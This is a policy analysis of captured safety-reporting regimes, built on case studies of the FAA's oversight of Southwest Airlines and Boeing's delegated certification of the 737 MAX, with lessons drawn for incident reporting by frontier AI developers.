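# Captured reporting regimes in aviation, finance and nuclear power, and their lessons for frontier AI

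## What a reporting regime is and how one is captured

A reporting regime is the set of rules and public bodies through which a company tells an authority about hazards, incidents or its own condition, and through which the authority responds. Airlines report cracks in their aircraft, banks report how much capital they hold, and nuclear operators report the faults they find during inspections. Regulators rely on these reports because the companies hold most of the facts. *Seeking Truth for Power*, by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, calls information the "lifeblood" of regulatory policy. It also quotes a 1950 US Supreme Court decision to explain that this information is hard to get because it is held by the people "who best can give it and who are most interested in not doing so".

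Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator habitually serves the interests of the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Money, career hopes or a shared outlook can cause it. A captured reporting regime may look healthy from outside because companies still file forms and officials still process them. In the first two decades of this century, reporting regimes failed in American aviation, American finance and Japanese nuclear power, and in each case the regulator was close to the industry. Whether a given failure counts as capture depends on the definition used and on evidence that can take years to surface.

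### From event to publication

Safety researchers have long treated reporting as a series of steps, some of which are prone to fail. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) used more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical facilities to build a seven-stage framework for handling near misses, events that could have done harm but did not. That framework covers what happens inside a company. Reporting from a company to a public authority can also be divided into seven steps: an event occurs, someone in the company knows of it, the company reports it, an authority receives the report, checks it, acts on it, and perhaps publishes its findings.

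Suppose a ferry's bow door fails to lock during a crossing, and a deckhand notices water on the car deck. Nobody is hurt. In a working reporting regime, the deckhand tells the master, the ferry company files a report, and an official at the maritime authority logs it. An inspector goes aboard and finds a worn latch. The authority orders new latches across the company's fleet and notifies other operators, who check theirs.

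Now suppose the authority has shared the company's view for years. The failure becomes more likely because the authority has let the company inspect the latches less often. The deckhand keeps quiet because the last person who complained to the authority was in trouble with the company within a week. If someone does file a report, it goes under "door maintenance", a heading the company and the authority agreed on, which has no box for water. The official who receives it hopes for a job at the company and puts it on the routine pile. The inspector phones the company's engineer instead of going aboard. The authority lets the company choose the repair date, and the notice never goes out because the company calls the matter commercially sensitive.

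Nobody in the story takes a bribe, and hardly anybody lies. Most of the lapses could also have happened innocently (an inspector with forty ships to cover might telephone too), so we can't tell from the unrepaired latch alone what went wrong at the authority.

Some leniency is deliberate. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and separated two aims: learning from incidents, and holding companies to account for them. Few systems achieve both. If a regulator fines companies for what they voluntarily report, they will stop reporting it. Leniency toward a company that reports on itself is therefore weak evidence of capture. It becomes a problem when it no longer brings in information, or when it extends to violations the company continues to commit.

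Wei and Heim also give a reason to want more than one source of reports. In a study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, one central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff accounted for 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that had already come from other sources. This kind of overlap lets an authority compare accounts, whereas one that hears only from the company has to investigate for itself.

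### What capture means

The classic statement of the theory is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state's power to coerce: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry is usually worth more than cash, because new firms would enter to share a subsidy. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Voters rarely stop such deals, because informing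 themselves and voting on each one would take far too much effort.

Stigler's method was to look at who gained. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits for trucks, and Stigler found the limits looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads ran longer hauls and so had less to fear from trucks. The pattern fits the theory. But any regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some, and this is the objection that Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, press against much of the work that followed. They ask for three things before anyone diagnoses capture:

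- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most claims of capture do not address intent and action. Carpenter and Moss's best illustration is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's wish for supervision while the supervision remained almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture occurred. Carpenter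 and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think it is far more common to find capture where there is none.

The definition depends on the public interest, which is hard to identify. In a later ProMarket article, Carpenter suggested inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This is useful for reporting regimes because the law usually specifies what a company must report, and often what the authority must then do, so an investigator can compare their conduct with their duties.

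The industries Stigler described wanted regulation because it protected them from competitors. A company that has to file reports mostly wants less regulation. When an industry gets rules or their enforcement weakened below what the law intended, Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture. Their *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* also separates weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if the regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the losses from capture, still reach the minimum net benefit that makes it worth having, and strong if they fall below that. Weak capture calls for repairing the regulation, and strong capture for abolishing it or starting over. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Reporting regimes may be more exposed to it than most, though, since a report that nobody reads can still reassure the public, which is roughly what Olney was recommending.

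Neither account covers in much depth officials who sincerely believe they are doing right. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American bank regulators before 2008 so often adopted the banks' positions without any sign of bribery. He proposed that regulators lean towards people they see as part of their own group, as higher in status, or as members of their social circle. Laboratory work supports each tendency. In one experiment, players offered more money to opponents labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the labels at random. The evidence from regulation itself is thinner and more anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, where an executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee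 replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak calls this cultural capture and says that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided an outcome. Kwak (2016) conceded the point again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind, so a shared outlook counts only if firms deliberately cultivated it for their own gain. That standard seems right for assigning blame, but it is probably too strict for judging whether a regime can be trusted with the next report, because an official who shares the company's outlook will accept the report without proper scrutiny whether or not anyone cultivated that outlook.

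### Deception, incapacity and deference

An honest regulator may have been deceived. In that case the failure is in the report, and the evidence is inside the company: a second set of records, messages about what to leave out, false answers to direct questions. The regulator's own files matter as much. If it already had the truth from another source and did nothing, the company's lie cannot be the whole explanation. The regulator's later behaviour is also evidence, since officials who have been deceived have little reason to shield the company that deceived them.

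A regulator may also lack the staff or skill to understand what it receives. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models a field in which knowledge is concentrated in the firm and the agency can learn only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. Moss and Carpenter conclude from the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complexity that decisions can favour industry even when the regulator is pursuing the public interest, and that relying on the industry may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Repeated errors in the industry's favour therefore do not prove capture. Better evidence comes from inside the agency. Staffing figures and requests for more inspectors point to incapacity. If managers overruled specialists who understood the problem, the agency had the skill, and the managers' reasons need to be examined.

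Some deference is lawful, because a legislature has told the authority to rely on the company. Officials who obey such a law are doing their job, even if the results are bad. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation voters have approved is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts on its own. But industries lobby legislatures too. *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* discusses a 2018 statute that required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, to hand more of its certification work to manufacturers. A former lawyer at the agency told the *New York Times* that the act "mandated regulatory capture". Judging such a case requires the text and date of the law, a record of who drafted it, and a comparison of what it required of officials with what they did, since the law does not explain any deference beyond what it required.

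These explanations can all be partly true of the same failure. On the FAA and Boeing, Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* lists a company's motive to withhold information, a subject too complex for a thinly staffed agency, and political and career influence.

Evidence that an agency was close to industry supports a claim of capture only if it concerns the people who handled the report in question. The Minerals Management Service oversaw American offshore drilling and also collected the government's oil revenue. After the Deepwater Horizon rig spilled roughly 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the agency looked like "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history" (Carrigan 2014, *Captured by Disaster*). The Interior Department's inspector general had already reported gifts from oil companies and sexual relationships between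 staff and people in the industry. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan argued that most of this went on in the revenue unit, which was separate from the safety regulators in both location and function. Congress, meanwhile, had for years questioned the agency mainly about revenue. Some evidence did concern the safety side. Kwak quotes an employee in Louisiana who said that almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies on the same platforms.

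A fair judgement must also rest on what the receiver knew at the time, because hindsight can mislead. Kwak grants that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, and that many of the bank regulators' choices were within the range of reasonable disagreement when they made them.

### The same questions for AI

Governments have begun to require reports of this kind from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union, and American states have since added their own requirements. These regimes start with the conditions that make others fragile, because a few firms hold the knowledge and the offices receiving the reports are new. A government may also gain from what it is told, or from keeping it quiet, a complication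 that Stigler's theory hardly addresses.

Four questions draw out the evidence, whatever the industry.

1. **What did the company know, and when?** Without dated proof of knowledge there may have been nothing to report, and no deception either.
2. **What did it report, and to whom?** A false report points towards deception. A true one that met with silence moves the inquiry to the receiver.
3. **What did the receiver do with it?** Checking, acting and publishing are separate duties, and an authority can do one and neglect the others. This is where capture, incapacity and deference come apart, if they come apart at all.
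4. **How did the truth come out?** It may emerge from the receiver's own checks, from a whistleblower (an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it), or from a second receiver, meaning a separate body that gets the same report or can demand the records behind it. Sometimes it takes a crash or a bank failure.

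## Southwest Airlines and the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes, 2007 to 2022

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had failed to check dozens of its Boeing 737s for cracks. The airline reported the lapse to the right official a day after finding it, but the official let the aircraft carry passengers for another eight days. The FAA had designed its disclosure programme to encourage honest reports, and the failure here was in how the agency handled one.

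### The bargain

Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports its own violation escapes a fine. The FAA settles the matter with an administrative step such as a letter of correction. Scovel (2008), in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, told a House committee what the airline must do in return. Calvin Scovel was inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, and so could audit the agency without answering to its managers. The main conditions were these:

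- the airline reports the violation before the FAA learns of it some other way;
- the violation does not look deliberate or cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate;
- the airline stops the violation immediately;
- it proposes a comprehensive fix for the underlying cause, with a schedule and a follow-up audit.

The report went to a principal inspector, the FAA official who oversaw one side of the airline's business, such as maintenance. In 2007 that inspector could accept a report and later close it without a manager's approval.

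Pilots, mechanics and other employees have their own programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which protects people who report mistakes from FAA enforcement and airline discipline. A review committee of company, union and FAA members decides which reports qualify. It should reject any that involve crime, drugs or alcohol, falsification, or intentional disregard for safety.

### March 2007

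Southwest had missed crack inspections required by an airworthiness directive, a mandatory FAA order about a known hazard. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The directive required airlines to inspect the fuselages of older 737s every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. An airline that finds it has missed such an inspection must ground the aircraft at once, and an FAA inspector who learns of the missed inspection must make sure the airline does so.

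Southwest discovered the lapse on 14 March. On 15 March one of its representatives told Douglas Gawadzinski, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline, that about 100 aircraft might be overdue. Gawadzinski did not order them grounded, but encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty.

The airline filed its disclosure on 19 March. It reported 47 aircraft, later corrected to 46, and falsely stated that it had stopped flying them uninspected. An exhibit to Scovel's testimony lists each aircraft's inspection date, and 12 of the 46 dates fall after 19 March. Gawadzinski knew the statement was false because he had given Southwest verbal permission to keep flying. On 20 March he accepted another disclosure, of missed rudder-system inspections on 70 aircraft.

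On 22 March an FAA inspector at Chicago's Midway airport saw a mechanic repairing a crack on a 737 that had flown the day before. The inspector believed the aircraft was on the list and went to the colleague who oversaw that fleet. The colleague agreed that it should have been on the ground and said that Gawadzinski had let Southwest keep using it.

Southwest declared the inspections complete on 23 March, though the exhibit dates the inspection of one of the five aircraft found to have cracks to 27 April. The longest recorded crack measured four inches. Scovel's office counted 61,224 flights in violation over a period of up to nine months, carrying an estimated six million passengers. Of those flights, 1,451 took place after the airline knew of the violation. During that time, several of the aircraft passed more than once through airports where Southwest could have inspected them.

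Gawadzinski's office also did little to check Southwest's paperwork. The airline's comprehensive fix was to counsel its compliance staff and add one employee. Gawadzinski accepted this in April and soon closed the file. Nobody in his office obtained the tail numbers of the overdue aircraft until November, eight months after the disclosure, so the FAA couldn't tell whether Southwest had listed them all. When Scovel's office asked the airline to check again in March 2008, Southwest found one it had left out, which had made 889 flights. By then Southwest had also reported four other violations of directives that year, one of them of the same crack directive on three aircraft.

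Gawadzinski knew the truth, so the false sentence could mislead only people who read the file later. He eventually told FAA investigators that he had been wrong to let the aircraft fly, and that "politically" he had expected a grounding to have "negative consequences for the FAA". By his own account, he was protecting the agency's standing.

### The inspectors who objected

Gawadzinski's superiors had received warnings about him since 2005. That September the FAA's regional manager ordered a review after Gawadzinski let Southwest self-disclose a violation that an inspector had already found. The reviewers found one questionable case and no systemic problem. In December a second review found that he had issued five advisory letters in cases that called for enforcement. The region took no action on either review. In June 2006 another team found a tense relationship between Gawadzinski and the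 office manager, and recommended team-building exercises. Three months later one of Gawadzinski's inspectors left the FAA and, within two weeks, was working for Southwest, where he was responsible for compliance with directives, voluntary disclosures and liaison with the FAA.

After the disclosure, the region kept commissioning reviews. By 16 April 2007, a team from another office had concluded that Southwest knowingly flew unairworthy aircraft and that Gawadzinski condoned it. The region moved him to another office and ordered two further inquiries, the second of which led to his admission in October. The FAA did not open enforcement action against the airline until 16 November.

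Soon after one of the two whistleblowing inspectors raised his concerns, an FAA hotline received a vague, anonymous complaint about him, and managers took him off oversight work for five months. Nobody substantiated the complaint. The office manager said Gawadzinski had told him that it came from a Southwest representative. This evidence is third-hand, but it is one of the few facts in the 2007 record suggesting that the airline targeted an inspector. Colleagues later scattered the inspector's papers and posted insulting signs near his desk, and in February 2008 someone delivered an implied death threat to his home.

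PBS NewsHour's *FAA Inspectors Claim Agency Was Lax on Safety Enforcement* includes further testimony. The second whistleblower, Douglas Peters, said the acting manager of the Southwest office visited him, pointed to Peters's family photographs and warned him not to jeopardise his own and his wife's careers. Mike Mills, the office manager who had reported Gawadzinski, said he lost his post within five days of reporting the missed rudder inspections. The FAA said this was because Mills had not resolved the conflicts in his office.

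James Oberstar, who chaired the committee, called it a "systematic breakdown". The FAA conceded serious lapses by "some individuals" in the local and regional offices. Scovel's evidence supports Oberstar's view of the region, since managers there knew about the practice and did not stop it. His evidence also covers a case outside Texas. During a mechanics' strike at Northwest Airlines in 2005, an FAA inspector questioned the training of replacement mechanics. The airline complained, and FAA managers confined him to office duties. The agency then told him that none of his concerns had merit, although its own second review had validated some of them.

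The FAA's missed inspections of Southwest are weaker evidence that it was close to the airline, because it often missed inspections of other airlines too. Each of 21 key inspections of Southwest had either never been done or was at least five years old, and the FAA had last reviewed the airline's system for complying with directives in 1999. But a 2005 audit of five other carriers had found that 26% of planned inspections were not done, and 42% at United.

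### The fine and the proposed remedies

The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in March 2008, after the House committee had begun to investigate. The airline later agreed to pay $7.5 million, which would double if it failed to make specified improvements, according to AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million*. FlightGlobal counted 13 improvements, covering the airline's processes, organisation and training, and an FAA spokeswoman said they went well beyond the legal minimum.

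Remedies for the regulator were Scovel's concern. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) contained eight formal recommendations, and the FAA answered each of them. The six that bear most directly on reporting were these:

| Remedy | FAA's reply, June 2008 |
|---|---|
| A manager reviews each disclosure before the FAA accepts or closes it | Agreed, with interim guidance already out |
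| Inspectors verify that the airline has fixed the cause, and check for repeats before accepting a new report | Agreed |
| Supervisory inspectors rotate periodically | Refused: relocating families was impractical, and principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year |
| A former inspector waits two years before representing, to the FAA, an airline he or she inspected | Agreed, with a new rule under way |
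| Headquarters and regional managers receive alerts about overdue inspections | Agreed |
| An independent body reporting to the head of the FAA investigates inspectors' safety concerns | Agreed in part, offering a new internal reporting channel |

The auditors called the last reply unacceptable because the new channel ran through the same part of the FAA that had mishandled the complaints. They also traced part of the problem to a 2003 customer service initiative that defined the FAA's customers as the people and companies that sought its services, which in practice meant airlines and repair stations. The auditors wanted a written commitment to the flying public.

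### The case for leniency

The FAA defended both programmes on the grounds that they reveal safety problems it would otherwise miss. The Southwest case partly supports this. The FAA had not reviewed the airline's system since 1999, so only Southwest was in a position to notice the missed inspections, and a promise of immunity may have encouraged it to report them the next day. Scovel accepted the point and said he did not want the FAA to return to relying mainly on fines. But he objected to a pattern of excessive leniency that could turn the programme into an "easy amnesty path" for repeat violators.

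The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014) includes a case where voluntary disclosure worked. One airline disclosed that an aircraft had made four flights on an expired battery. It traced the mistake to its parts-tracking system, fixed it, and had no more such incidents. By then 98% of the large scheduled and charter carriers had taken part in the programme.

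But the defence fails where the FAA would have learned of the event anyway. Scovel gave the example of a Continental Airlines mechanic who died when he was sucked into an engine during maintenance. The pilots reported the accident through ASAP and the committee accepted the report, even though the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, examines every fatal accident and would have told the FAA what it found. The guidance did not rule out accepting such reports.

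### The second round, 2018 to 2020

In April 2020 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures of wrongdoing in federal agencies, sent the Department of Transportation eight allegations from four whistleblowers about the same FAA office overseeing Southwest. The FAA's own Office of Audit and Evaluation investigated them for the department (Department of Transportation, 2022). Much of the evidence came from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), an audit prompted by a hotline complaint in early 2018. The investigators upheld most of the allegations. They found no specific support for one about overworked mechanics, and could not establish that the FAA had systematically conspired to hide serious incidents.

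They did find that the ASAP committee had accepted reports that broke its rules. Union members pushed to accept everything, and company members wanted cases closed quickly. A former FAA member described meetings with two or three people from the FAA and nine or ten from the carrier. The FAA's members often gave way because they believed their managers would not back them. Several interviewees also said that company and union members had worked out which FAA representatives were "more lenient", and that difficult cases were sometimes held until one of them was available.

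In February 2019 a Southwest crew tried three times to land in severe wind at Bradley airport in Connecticut, damaged both wings, and diverted with little fuel left. The committee accepted the pilots' report and closed it while the NTSB was still investigating. It also accepted a report of a runway overrun at Burbank, California, without reviewing the cockpit voice recording, in which the NTSB later found "highly unprofessional" conduct by the first officer.

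Senate Commerce Committee investigators described one case in a December 2020 report. In January 2020 a Southwest crew noticed a fault in the elevator, which controls the aircraft's pitch, and flew on to their destination. They flew another leg with the same fault before reporting it. Mechanics found a misrouted control cable rubbing against the airframe. Patrick Minnehan, who managed ASAP for the FAA at Southwest, excluded the report on 13 February because the conduct was intentional. Southwest kept the case open. Minnehan left for a promotion in mid-March, and his successor accepted the report in April. The Senate account relies heavily on whistleblowers, and the FAA had no chance to comment before publication, but the FAA's own investigators also concluded that the ASAP committee should not have accepted the report.

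The other programme failed in its handling of errors in the load and balance figures that pilots need to set up an aircraft for take-off. In February 2018 Southwest disclosed an error on one flight, when the FAA was already investigating because more pilots had been filing safety reports. Southwest and the FAA agreed that the airline would audit a quarter of its daily flights, look into any error above 300 pounds, and report through the disclosure programme only those above 1,500 pounds.

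The 1,500-pound figure came from Southwest, which had concluded from its own analysis that smaller errors did not harm safety. FAA officials refused to adopt it as the definition of "accurate" but still used it as the reporting threshold, so the airline's view of which errors mattered determined which ones its regulator heard about. Auditors later counted more than 4,000 errors of 300 pounds or more between March 2018 and July 2019, and found that FAA inspectors had not checked whether Southwest was investigating them. An inspector told the auditors that handling the errors this way reduced the "administrative burden".

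In January 2020 the FAA proposed a $3.92 million penalty against Southwest for flying 44 aircraft with incorrect weight data. Southwest paid $200,000 in 2021, and the FAA deferred the rest because of the airline's corrective work. Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines* quoted the airline's explanation that data had gone wrong in a transfer between computer systems and that Southwest had found, reported and fixed the problem itself within months. The wider weight errors eventually fell, and from September 2020 the error rate stayed below 0.5% in data that the inspector general's auditors verified.

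Bobby Boutris, one of the 2008 whistleblowers, was still inspecting Southwest, and from late 2017 he raised the alarm again, this time about 88 used aircraft the airline had bought from foreign operators. The FAA allows private designees to make airworthiness findings, much as it allowed Boeing, on a larger scale, to certify the 737 MAX on its behalf. Designees had approved 71 of the aircraft on the same day the repair station inspected them, relying on the airline's summaries. A full records check in 2018 found 360 major repairs that Southwest had not known about. The FAA let the airline keep flying the aircraft while it inspected them in stages.

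### Why the reforms did not hold

Requiring a manager's signature suited the office as it was in 2007. The manager, Mills, had been complaining about Gawadzinski for two years, and the requirement would have brought the crack disclosure to his desk. By 2018 the leniency came from higher up, so a second signature added little. Two principal inspectors described a headquarters director who visited Dallas and reportedly apologised to Southwest because the local office had been "heavy-handed", without first speaking to its staff. A division manager who had taken over running the office named better relations with the airline as one of his goals.

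The signature also often had little evidence behind it. The inspector general's auditors sampled 110 disclosures from ten airlines for their 2014 audit, and 42 lacked enough information to show that the fix was in place and working. Inspectors at seven of the ten FAA offices did not routinely read the airlines' follow-up audits, and three airlines had not carried them out. The electronic form had no field for the cause of a violation, so inspectors spotted repeat violations mostly from memory, and that knowledge was lost when staff left. One new inspector accepted three reports of flights with too few cabin crew before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

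That finding complicates the case for rotation, the remedy that the FAA refused. The Southwest office had 16 changes in its management team between June 2019 and the 2022 investigation, and whistleblowers blamed much of this turnover on the airline's influence. Rotating staff on a fixed schedule would at least prevent an airline from influencing who leaves. Without better records, though, the office would lose what each departing inspector knew about past reports.

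The cooling-off period was too narrow to cover the ties that worried staff a decade later. As the FAA outlined it in 2008, it applied to inspectors who joined an airline they had inspected. Southwest's director of maintenance had been an FAA manager in another region, where he served alongside the headquarters director responsible for airline oversight. The FAA had sent the headquarters director to help restructure its Southwest office after the 2008 hearings. The acting principal maintenance inspector was married to the head of maintenance at a repair station that worked for Southwest, and the FAA removed the inspector from the post only after a whistleblower objected.

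Meanwhile ASAP had hardly changed. AIN's *DOT IG* (2009) reported that auditors had called it a "missed opportunity" that was open to abuse. Four of their eight recommendations were still open when the Senate committee reported in 2020. The FAA's general policy had also become more lenient, and from 2015 its Compliance Philosophy favoured correcting disclosed errors over punishing them. Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020) quoted the auditors' finding that the agency was "not yet effectively navigating the balance" between collaboration and risk.

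Lack of staff explains some of this. Minnehan's committee received 100 to 150 reports a week. In March 2026, the inspector general's office was still urging the FAA, in testimony to Congress, to strengthen its oversight of airline maintenance and its inspector staffing (Behm, 2026), although that advice concerned the whole industry. Overwork doesn't account for the cases that mattered most. Inspectors understood the crack directive, the elevator fault and the foreign aircraft well enough to object, but their objections failed at higher levels.

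The demand for an independent investigator got furthest, though it took an act of Congress. In 2012 lawmakers called for a whistleblower investigation office, and the FAA persuaded them to let its existing Office of Audit and Evaluation fill the role. The Senate committee found that the office was short of staff and often sent complaints back to the branch they concerned. The office did report directly to the head of the FAA, as the inspector general had wanted. In October 2019 its director used that access to urge Administrator Steve Dickson to ground the foreign aircraft Southwest had yet to inspect. Dickson declined and gave the airline several more months.

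## Boeing's authority to certify the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf

Boeing's own employees made most of the safety findings for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a new MAX flown by Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In each, false readings from a sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly forced the nose down.

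Much of the evidence about what Boeing told the FAA comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

### How the delegation worked

American law makes the FAA responsible for approving new aircraft designs but lets it delegate certification work to qualified private people. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too. The FAA delegates this work because it has too few staff to check everything itself and because manufacturers' engineers know their products in detail.

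Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them Boeing employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A rule issued that year created Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA authorises a whole company. The rule widened the range of tasks a company could take on and made more companies eligible. The FAA had it fully in place by 2009. For Boeing, the process on a new design ran as follows:

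1. The FAA authorised Boeing to act for it, and Boeing set up a unit inside the company to do so.
2. Boeing appointed about 1,500 of its employees to the unit. Their title during the MAX programme was "authorized representative". Boeing paid them and supervised them.
3. The FAA decided which certification tasks to keep. The programme's purpose was to delegate low-risk or well-understood work, so that the FAA could concentrate on anything new or safety-critical.
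4. On a delegated task, Boeing had to show that the design met the FAA's standard, and a representative, acting for the FAA, decided whether it did.
5. The FAA reviewed the unit's work according to risk and issued a type certificate, which approves a design. It remained responsible for the result.

The 2005 rule also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA, which wanted its engineers to field fewer questions. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators. The panel found that representatives could contact the FAA only on technical points about how to show compliance, and that this prevented "free communication of issues/concerns". A representative with doubts about a design would ordinarily take them to colleagues at Boeing.

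In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The work it first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the software involved in the crashes. The panel counted 24 engineers, six of them senior, in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, or about one engineer for every 60 Boeing representatives.

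Industry contributed to this growth. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with companies on problems in its certification process, and the FAA set up a committee. Its co-chairs were Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA directorate for large passenger aircraft, and a lead adviser in Boeing's delegated programme. The FAA then drew on the committee's recommendations to expand delegation. Unions for FAA engineers and inspectors objected in February 2017, writing that expecting a for-profit company always to judge its own designs correctly "contradicts human nature".

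Congress widened delegation again in the FAA's 2018 reauthorization law, which a former FAA lawyer accused of mandating capture. Brookings attributed the change partly to Boeing's political power. The law also required the FAA to set up an office to improve how it managed delegated companies. The MAX had already been certified, so the law can't explain its approval, but it shows which way policy was moving shortly before the first crash.

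### What the software did

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It fitted the 737 with larger engines in a different position, which made the aircraft unstable in certain flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, without any command from the pilots.

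The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS took its reading from only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly, as it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

Boeing had a financial reason to play the system down. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest, it had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have approached $400 million. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training instead, and estimated that pilots could finish it in about two hours.

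### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

Boeing staff met in June 2013 to decide how to describe MCAS. According to the meeting record, if they presented it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name inside the company and to tell outsiders that it was an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorized representative agreed, and the House committee's staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA. Boeing's lawyer later assured the committee that those at the meeting had decided to keep the name MCAS, but left out what they had agreed to tell outsiders.

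In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the stabilizer at low speeds and exert more control over the aircraft. Two senior managers on the programme approved the change. Hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. House staff could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval with Forkner's request. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed after the redesign.

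It would be wrong to say that the FAA never learned of the redesign, because one of its offices did.

| FAA office | Its part in the MAX | What it knew of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Handled pilot training requirements and agreed to remove MCAS from the manual | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's unit and had delegated the MCAS work to it | Nothing until after the crash, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans |
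| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Supplied FAA test pilots for the flight tests | Knew in 2016 and did not tell the other two |

The most damaging evidence dates from November 2012, before the redesign. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the condition "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, or that Boeing told its customers or their pilots.

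The same staff acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share the result, and Boeing gave this as its reason for not sending the documents. The staff still called the silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" and said it made a strong case for a disclosure requirement. The FAA had let representatives decide whether a design met the standard without making sure it would hear about evidence that the design did not.

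Some representatives saw the danger. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which the software counteracted the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, another questioned its repeated activation and the effect of faulty readings. Boeing reviewed that concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Neither concern reached the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told House staff that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the 10-second result. If that is accurate, part of what looks like concealment from the FAA was Boeing's failure to inform its own managers.

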